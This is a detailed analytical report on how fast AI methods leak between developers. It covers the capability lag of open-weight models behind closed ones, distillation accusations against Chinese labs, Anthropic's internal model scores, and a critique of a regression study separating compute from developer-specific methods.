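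Knowledge spreads more slowly by other measures. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to scientific papers to track the spread of knowledge between American companies. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures probably reflect how long companies take to build on an idea, since a company can learn about an idea long before publishing work that cites it.

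Copying also costs money. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* examined 48 products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries and found that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original on average and took about 70% as long. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how that didn't appear in its patents. GLM-5's sparse attention shows that a single well-documented step can be cheap to copy, but data and training environments are much less well documented.

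### Techniques missing from the table

The lag table has a serious selection bias. A technique appears in it only if someone published it or outsiders discovered it, and only if another developer then used it. Every entry began with a developer that publishes its work, and none began as a secret at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A similar table from August 2024 would have left out reasoning training, which was then perhaps the most valuable secret in the industry.

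The seven lags have a median of seven months, but a few hidden techniques could change that a good deal. If four other valuable techniques had stayed secret for over 14 months, the median of all eleven would be 13 months. If there were eight, more than half of the fifteen techniques would not have spread at all. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the number of hidden techniques is closer to zero or to 20.

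The table also exaggerates how much faster techniques spread now than they used to, because it omits recent methods that haven't spread yet. The three shortest lags all belong to methods published since September 2025. A method published in January 2026 that takes 14 months to spread couldn't be in the table by December 2026.

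## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Outsiders can't tell when a developer discovered a technique it keeps secret, but they can test the models that use it. A model's scores reflect everything that went into it, published or not. If the leading developers had many valuable secrets, others would probably take a long time to match their models. The capability lag is the time between one model reaching a score and another matching it. Recent estimates of the lag for the best open-weight models range from two to ten months, depending mostly on the tests used.

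### Computing a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Artificial Analysis is a testing company. The method counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a closed model with at least the same score was publicly available.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached around 1 September 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No developer released a better open-weight model over the next month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from late October, and counting from then would give a lag of about 52 days.

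| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lags for the first two releases start on the days OpenAI launched GPT-4o and o1-preview. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Ergo's lag was 177 days by 3 December, nearly twice that of K3.1 Pro. The table shows no clear trend in the lag over two and a half years.

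Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in an open model's score can change its lag a lot. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (released 20 April 2026) scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which gives a lag of 153 days. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, the lag would have been 256 days, because GPT-5 had already scored 150.0 in August 2025. Epoch's range of uncertainty for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the lag of a single model can easily be off by several months.

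### Averages, private tests and eras

Averages over many models are steadier than comparisons of individual models. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its May 2026 analysis found a lag of four months, or eight points, for the period since January. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so it is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

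The points and the months don't fit together very well. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate eight points would take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The mismatch arises partly because the first closed model to pass an open-weight model's score often passes it by a wide margin. If the best closed score had risen steadily instead of in jumps, it would have reached that level earlier.

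Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is longer than the lag of open-weight models, even though the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The average includes an earlier period when Chinese models were much further behind and Meta's Llama models led the open-weight field.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see. Each lag was the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Thresholds were five percentage points apart for most benchmarks, and the analysis produced about 110 usable lags.

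The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers train more heavily on material that resembles public tests, or filter the test questions out of their data less carefully. But the lag measured on private tests may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, whose setups sometimes make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, FrontierMath, which could have helped its models reach score thresholds earlier.

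The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that a benchmark is only useful in the period it was made for, since developers soon master it. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose four benchmarks for each. The agent benchmarks cover command-line work, web research, software engineering and customer service in banking. Within each era, they scaled the results so that the best one on each benchmark was 100, then averaged the four scores.

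By this measure, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the start of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues say the catch-up time has halved with each era. That trend is based on three points and depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, stayed ahead of open-weight models for six months. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus because it was more reliable in practice.

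The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with the first closed model of an era, but closed developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. An open-weight model can therefore beat Opus 4.5 quickly and still be several releases behind.

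### Hacking and other specialized skills

Computer security is the best-studied single skill, and the lag there seems to be longer than average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports results from a version of Epoch's index made up of security tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on that index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

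AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found in its July 2026 report on trends in frontier AI that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. The lag was four months on short, narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 from June 2026 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It was seven months on long exercises that simulate an attack on a whole network, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for older open-weight models. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

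Scores that a developer publishes at launch can suggest a very different gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can work out how to attack a flaw. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is more informative because it combines several tests.

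Open-weight models also seem to lag further behind closed ones on long or unusual tasks in other fields. Epoch AI found them about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Estimate | Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, Progress Index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
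| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average on the ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average on the ECI since January | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on four agent tests | 4.8 and 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Security tasks | 4–7 months |
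| Barry | October 2026 | Epoch's security index | 6–7 months |

The longer estimates of the lag are probably closer to what a demanding user would notice. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet SemiAnalysis preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to the software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

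### What a short lag says about techniques

A developer can match a rival's score without knowing how the rival reached it, so a lag of four months doesn't measure how long a technique stays secret. The lag is also shorter than the median time that even published techniques take to spread.

Tuning to benchmarks makes the lag look shorter than it is. A developer can build reinforcement-learning environments that closely resemble the tasks in a public test, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. Epoch AI notes some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed developers. The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. When Moonshot announced K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01,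 2026). Those results put K3 roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol, while Raschka's index puts it 95 days behind the closed frontier.

Open-weight developers have far less compute than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably trail even if they knew every method those companies use. Yet in Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot must have made up for most of the difference in some other way, possibly through better public techniques, techniques of its own, or the outputs of stronger models.

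### How distillation works

The original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, needs access to the stronger model's probabilities. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. For each token, training reduces

−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p is the teacher's probability for token x and q is the student's. If the teacher gives "sofa" 60% and "couch" 40%, the student learns both numbers from a single example.

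A rival normally gets only text from a closed model. It has to train on the one token the teacher happened to pick, x*, and the quantity to reduce becomes

−log q(x*)

This is ordinary fine-tuning on machine-written examples. It needs more of them because each answer contains only one of the possible wordings, such as "sofa" or "couch". A developer collects prompts in an area where its model (the student) is weak and sends them to the teacher. It discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and trains the student on the rest. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts.

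Distillation can take very little compute. DeepSeek used examples from R1 to teach reasoning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had been pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens. The examples came to 4 billion tokens, so one pass through them took roughly 1/4,500 of the pretraining compute. DeepSeek had already done the compute-intensive part, which was using reinforcement learning to find out what good reasoning looks like.

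But the saving applies only to that part, and the Qwen models still needed their 18 trillion tokens of pretraining. Epoch AI examined distillation and hiring talented researchers as ways for developers with little compute to keep up. Distillation can't replace a strong base model, the software for a large training run, or practice in environments where an agent has to recover from its own mistakes.

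Closed developers make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning. A rival that sees only the final answer to a mathematics problem learns far less than one that sees every step. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts an early dispute in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing the hidden reasoning and using it to build R1. The article argues that distillation is also used by developers who aren't imitators, since much of the daily work of improving any model is producing good synthetic data, often with the help of other models.

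### The dispute over distillation

In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detail, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude that it judged to be attempts at distillation. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

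At Epoch's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, the roughly 3.5 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and DeepSeek would yield 35 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V4's pretraining, but about nine times the amount DeepSeek used to teach reasoning to the Qwen models. So the alleged distillation could have made a real difference to post-training. The numbers don't show how much of the text the companies trained on, or how much distillation Anthropic failed to detect.

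Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, gave probably the most balanced assessment in her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She said there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies and that it clearly helped them, but that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, mainly the creation of training data, but it can't copy a whole model. She also pointed to genuine innovation in China and to other leaks, including through researchers who change employers and through break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers.

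Toner acknowledged that no one can tell from public information how large the effect is. All three American companies considered the activity a breach of their terms of service, but she noted that researchers and the companies themselves routinely use the same technique. A filter strict enough to stop a distiller will probably also block some ordinary customers who send many similar requests.

Moonshot rejected the charge. In the commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, She Zongming (2026) paraphrases a company representative as saying that K3's gains came mainly from original work on its architecture, not from distilling existing models. The commentary lists Kimi Delta Attention, Attention Residuals, the sparse expert design and Moonshot's optimizer as innovations that distillation could not have produced.

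The reply is true but doesn't settle the dispute. A closed model's answers don't reveal its architecture, and anyone can inspect K3's. Some of the listed innovations build on other people's published work, such as Muon and Nvidia's latent experts, but they didn't come from Claude or GPT. However, a better architecture makes pretraining more efficient, and a developer could still use a rival's outputs in post-training. The obvious test would be a version of K3 trained without outputs from other companies' models, which Moonshot hasn't published.

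Her second argument is based on K3.1 Pro. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation over the summer, and Chinese developers then released no new flagship for about two months. Sceptics took the lull as proof that the Chinese developers depended on distillation. When K3.1 Pro arrived, it trailed the closed frontier by 64 days, compared with 95 for K3. If distillation had been the main source of progress and the defences had worked, the lag should have grown. But outsiders don't know how well the defences worked, and Moonshot could have kept text it had collected earlier.

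Copying Claude Fable 5.1 probably wasn't the main source of K3.1 Pro's ability, because Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1, only about 52 days after Fable 5.1's release. In that time Moonshot would have had to collect the outputs, train on them and test the result, which is possible for a short round of fine-tuning. It would have had much more time to distill older Claude models.

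### Models that nobody outside can use

All the lags above compare open-weight models with released closed ones. Developers finish models well before they release them, and use them internally in the meantime. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published scores for three unreleased Anthropic models alongside those for its products. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and 机器之心 lists them:

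| Claude model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | around 1 September | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 186.3 |

The November internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model. That gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) compares it to the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. When Fable 5.2 was released, it already trailed Anthropic's September internal model by 2.4 points. A commenter on Lifland's post estimated that Anthropic's public models trail its internal ones by two to three months, which fits these dates.

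Anthropic's scores aren't interchangeable with Epoch's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the public index, about five points lower than Anthropic's figure. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, so its score of 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra may be a little too low. OpenAI has also published the pretraining loss of an unreleased model, which is lower than Astra's, but no comparable capability score.

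A rough estimate of the gap assumes that the open-weight K3.1 Pro would score the same as Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's scale, as it did on Raschka's index. It would then be 4.8 points behind Fable 5.2 and 11.7 points behind the November internal model, more than twice as far. The lag in time increases less. Anthropic had an internal model above Fable 5.1's level in August, so by early December K3.1 Pro trailed the company's internal work by at least three to four months, compared with three months for its released models.

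If Anthropic takes two or three months to release a model as good as its November one, and an open-weight developer takes another three or four to match it, the total wait will be five to seven months. Measured by private tests, it could be closer to a year.

Delays between training and release aren't new. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, the first Fable model came out 114 days later. The comparison is also a little unfair to the open-weight developers, since Moonshot and Zhipu presumably have unreleased models too and have published no scores for them.

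## Statistical estimates of compute, shared progress and secret methods

A closed developer may be ahead because it has better methods or because it trains with more compute, and a capability lag alone doesn't show which. Statisticians can try to separate the two if they have data on enough models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models, and that companies' own methods matter mainly for smaller ones. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability. The two claims cover different years, and the compute figures behind the first are less reliable than its headline suggests.

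### One equation for 809 models

The study measures performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after correcting the scores for random guessing. For a model with score y and training compute C, the equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score. Scores can't go above 100%, so equal gains in ability produce smaller gains in percentage points near the top, and log-odds correct for this. β₀ is a constant. β is the increase in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute, estimated at 0.79. A model at 50% would therefore reach 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

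The next two terms measure differences between models that used equal amounts of compute. The period effect δ is the average improvement since the first of three periods, which runs from October 2022 to September 2023. Mertens and colleagues treat it as shared progress. The developer effect ν, which they call the "secret sauce", is a company's average advantage over small developers. The remainder for each individual model goes into ε.

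Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

M = 10^(effect / β)

The period effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to that power is 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

The study then estimates how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. This is hard because the factors overlap, since large companies also train large models. The study therefore uses a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation, developers alone 30%, and both together 50%. Compute would add 40 percentage points if it came first and 20 if it came second, so its share would be the average, 30%. Developers would get the remaining 20%.

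Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation and differences between individual models explain 47%, which leaves about a fifth for developers and shared progress together. For the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%. Differences between developers explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress never explains more than about 10%. Shared progress may still have been important, because a method that helps every new model equally does little to explain why some new models beat others.

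### The best models and the smallest ones

The figure of 80–90% for compute comes from a separate calculation about the top-scoring models. The best model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period, with a score of 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last, with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The table shows that change in log-odds, next to a similar comparison of the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

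| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would predict a larger improvement than the one observed. GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size, which accounts for the −1.3. In the second comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally. If small developers are included, the reduction in compute is close to 8,000-fold.

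The Minitron case needs a correction. Nvidia made the model by cutting down a finished model with 15 billion parameters and then training what remained on 94 billion tokens, with the original as teacher. The study's figure for its compute, 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, matches that last step alone:

6 × 4.2 billion × 94 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹

Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times the figure for Flan-UL2. Only a company that already has a large model can make a small one with this little compute.

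### What a developer effect contains

The following factors come from the study's coefficients. Each one compares a company with small developers.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61× |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5× |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23× |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13× |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10× |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9× |
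| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7× |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6× |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5× |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3× |

A developer effect probably includes anything that raises a company's scores without adding to its counted compute. This is a more likely explanation than superior secret methods for why Microsoft and Nvidia rank far above OpenAI and Anthropic in those years. Mertens and colleagues mention fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, teacher models and engineering. Microsoft's best-known models of the period, the small Phi series, were trained heavily on synthetic text generated by larger models. The calculation doesn't include the compute used for those larger models.

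Tuning a model to the test would produce the same result. Phi's training text resembled textbooks and exercises, which prepare a model well for an academic multiple-choice test but may help less with an agent's work. On MATH Level 5, a harder mathematics test, the study found larger differences between individual models and somewhat larger developer effects, which it interpreted as a sign that some developers had targeted mathematics.

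The developer effect can also include published methods. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of theirs, and these count as developer effects until others adopt them. Conversely, if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all discovered the same technique and kept it private, part of its benefit could be counted as shared progress. The benefit of a secret method that a company used in only one model would be included in ε.

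The estimates for closed developers are also by far the least precise. OpenAI's standard error is nearly as large as its estimated effect. With the slope fixed, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fifth as efficient as small developers to about 550 times as efficient. So the study gives good evidence that companies differ, but very little about the companies whose secrets matter most.

Differences within companies are easier to establish. After adjustment for compute, period and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of these models were specialized, and others were probably failures or experiments. The spread fits the ablation experiments, in which developers couldn't reliably predict from papers which methods would work together. Evidently, a company's methods don't guarantee an efficient model even when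 its own staff use them.

### Kaplan's claims about Claude

Kaplan's article, published on 4 December 2026, was mainly about how companies could agree to slow AI development. He argued that algorithms had improved so fast in recent years that training compute was now a poor guide to a model's capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less.

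His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan suggested a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

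These are a company's statements about itself, and nobody outside it can check them. They are still fairly credible, because both men used the figures to argue that regulators should cover models trained with as little as 10²⁵ FLOP, and McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

Anthropic releases small and medium-sized models as well as large ones, so "most" of its models could fall below the limit even if the largest didn't. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first Opus 4 models. After reading the announcement, Nesov halved the estimated training effort from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. The original post says that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning,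 so the company didn't get below the limit by leaving post-training out of the count.

The figure leaves out compute used outside the final run. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and synthetic data. A company with more chips can test more methods and then use the best of them to train an efficient model. The regression would count this advantage as a developer effect, even though it came partly from compute.

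The new limit matters a lot for comparisons with open-weight developers. DeepSeek-V4's final training run used about 10²⁵ FLOP. If a leading Claude model used 5 × 10²⁵, only five times as much, then much of its lead must come from other sources, such as better data, more experiments or undisclosed methods. If Claude used 5 × 10²⁶, fifty times as much, compute alone could explain far more of the lead.

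### How errors in compute become secret methods

The same logic applies inside the regression. Closed developers don't publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates them. Suppose such an estimate is five times too high. The equation then credits compute with

0.79 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.55

in log-odds that really came from something else. With the slope held fixed, the developer effect is 0.55 too low. If this were true of all the Anthropic models in the data, the company's effect would rise from 0.74 to 1.29 and its compute factor from 9× to 43×. In other words, a fivefold error in compute becomes a fivefold error in the secret sauce. A new regression wouldn't give exactly this result, because correcting the most compute-intensive models would also make the slope steeper.

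The study may overestimate GPT-4.5's compute. It uses about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while another outside guess is about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth of that. With the lower number, compute contributes 1.9 to the improvement since Llama 2 70B instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5's strange inefficiency shrinks from −1.3 to −0.3. Compute would then account for about three quarters of the total change of 2.5, which is still the largest part, but methods could account for more than the study's estimate implies.

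The study repeats the analysis without the 16 estimated models and still finds that compute dominates. In this version the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, with 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. That number matches

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁵

which counts all of V3's parameters. But V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a factor of 18 lower. The change in score from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 is about 1.8 in log-odds. At the study's main slope, compute explains 1.5 of this with the higher figure and only 0.5 with the lower one. The mistake probably also explains why DeepSeek, of all companies, is at the bottom of the table. An 18-fold correction would raise its factor from 2.3× to about 42× for models of this kind.

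The slope is another weak point. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on smaller groups of models, and the published coefficients imply very different amounts of shared progress.

| Models | Number | Gain from ten times the compute (log-odds) | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
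| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

The two middle estimates aren't statistically distinguishable from no progress. Among the models with the most compute, extra compute helps much less and shared progress looks much more important. With their slope of 0.47 and the lower guess for GPT-4.5, compute contributes 1.1 out of 2.5, less than half. This calculation is rough, but its inputs are at least as plausible as the original ones.

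The 5,000-fold increase in compute also depends on the starting point. The study's first frontier model is Llama, although GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was far stronger than Llama 2 70B. Starting from GPT-4 would give a much smaller increase.

Compute was probably still the largest single influence on performance up to early 2025, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 80–90%. Even if the study is right about that period, Kaplan could be right about what followed. The study's data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including o1. When Mertens and colleagues added those models, compute became less important at the frontier. Developers had also increased their training budgets enormously over the study's two and a half years, whereas Kaplan describes a company that mostly kept its 2026 runs below a fixed amount of compute, and if compute hardly grows, improvements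 have to come from elsewhere.

### What loss curves add

Kaplan's article was a response to OpenAI's chief scientist, whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in the test text.

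GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. A model with a loss of 0.91 typically assigns the correct token a probability of e⁻⁰·⁹¹ ≈ 40%, compared with 47% at a loss of 0.761.

Most of the improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's losses are lower than OpenAI's because Anthropic used a different test text, so they don't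 show which company is ahead.

The charts plot loss against time, so they don't show whether new secret methods caused the 2026 acceleration. A developer can lower its loss by using more compute, better data or better methods. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If a new model had a lower loss than an old one at equal compute, the difference would measure efficiency directly. Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ FLOP is a first step, but it gives no number for any particular model.

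gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for OpenAI's curve. The company had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it finished a model, known as Spud, that combined two years of research, and it then used chips that it had been unable to exploit before. Methods and compute would have arrived together. If this is right, OpenAI had been accumulating pretraining methods long before they had much effect on its products, and outsiders looking at those products would have underestimated how much it knew.

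Part of the curve's shape could also be an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-token file is 900, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, the loss per token rises to 900 / 950 ≈ 0.95, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected change like this could hide real progress between 2023 and 2024. The test set is also small.

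Developers can deliberately distort the loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could be very capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite. Less obvious changes, such as training on a different objective, could also raise the loss without making the finished model worse.

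The curves are more informative about methods when models have the same loss. The three Sonnet models had almost identical losses of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Pretraining can't explain the difference, just as it couldn't explain OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. It's still unclear whether the gains came from a better reinforcement-learning method or from more reinforcement learning, because the developers haven't published the compute for each stage.

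Open-weight models allow a similar comparison across many developers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly reasoning models improve when their base model's loss stays fixed. At fixed loss, their scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether the loss was measured on code, web text or other pretraining data. So roughly half of the recent progress in open-weight models seems to have come from work after pretraining. The proportion for closed models could be quite different.

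### Yearly gains in efficiency

Researchers often summarize gains in compute efficiency as a yearly rate. They usually call these gains algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the name is misleading because some of the gains come from better data.

| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining efficiency | about 3× |
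| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2023–early 2025 | Average MMLU-Pro scores at equal compute | about 3.5× |
| Ho and co-authors, December 2025 | Recent models | Scores on many benchmarks | about 6× |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest models | 2023–2024 | Compute needed to score 15% | about 14× |
| Analysis from December 2025 | 2023–2025 | Least compute needed to reach a score | 16–60× |

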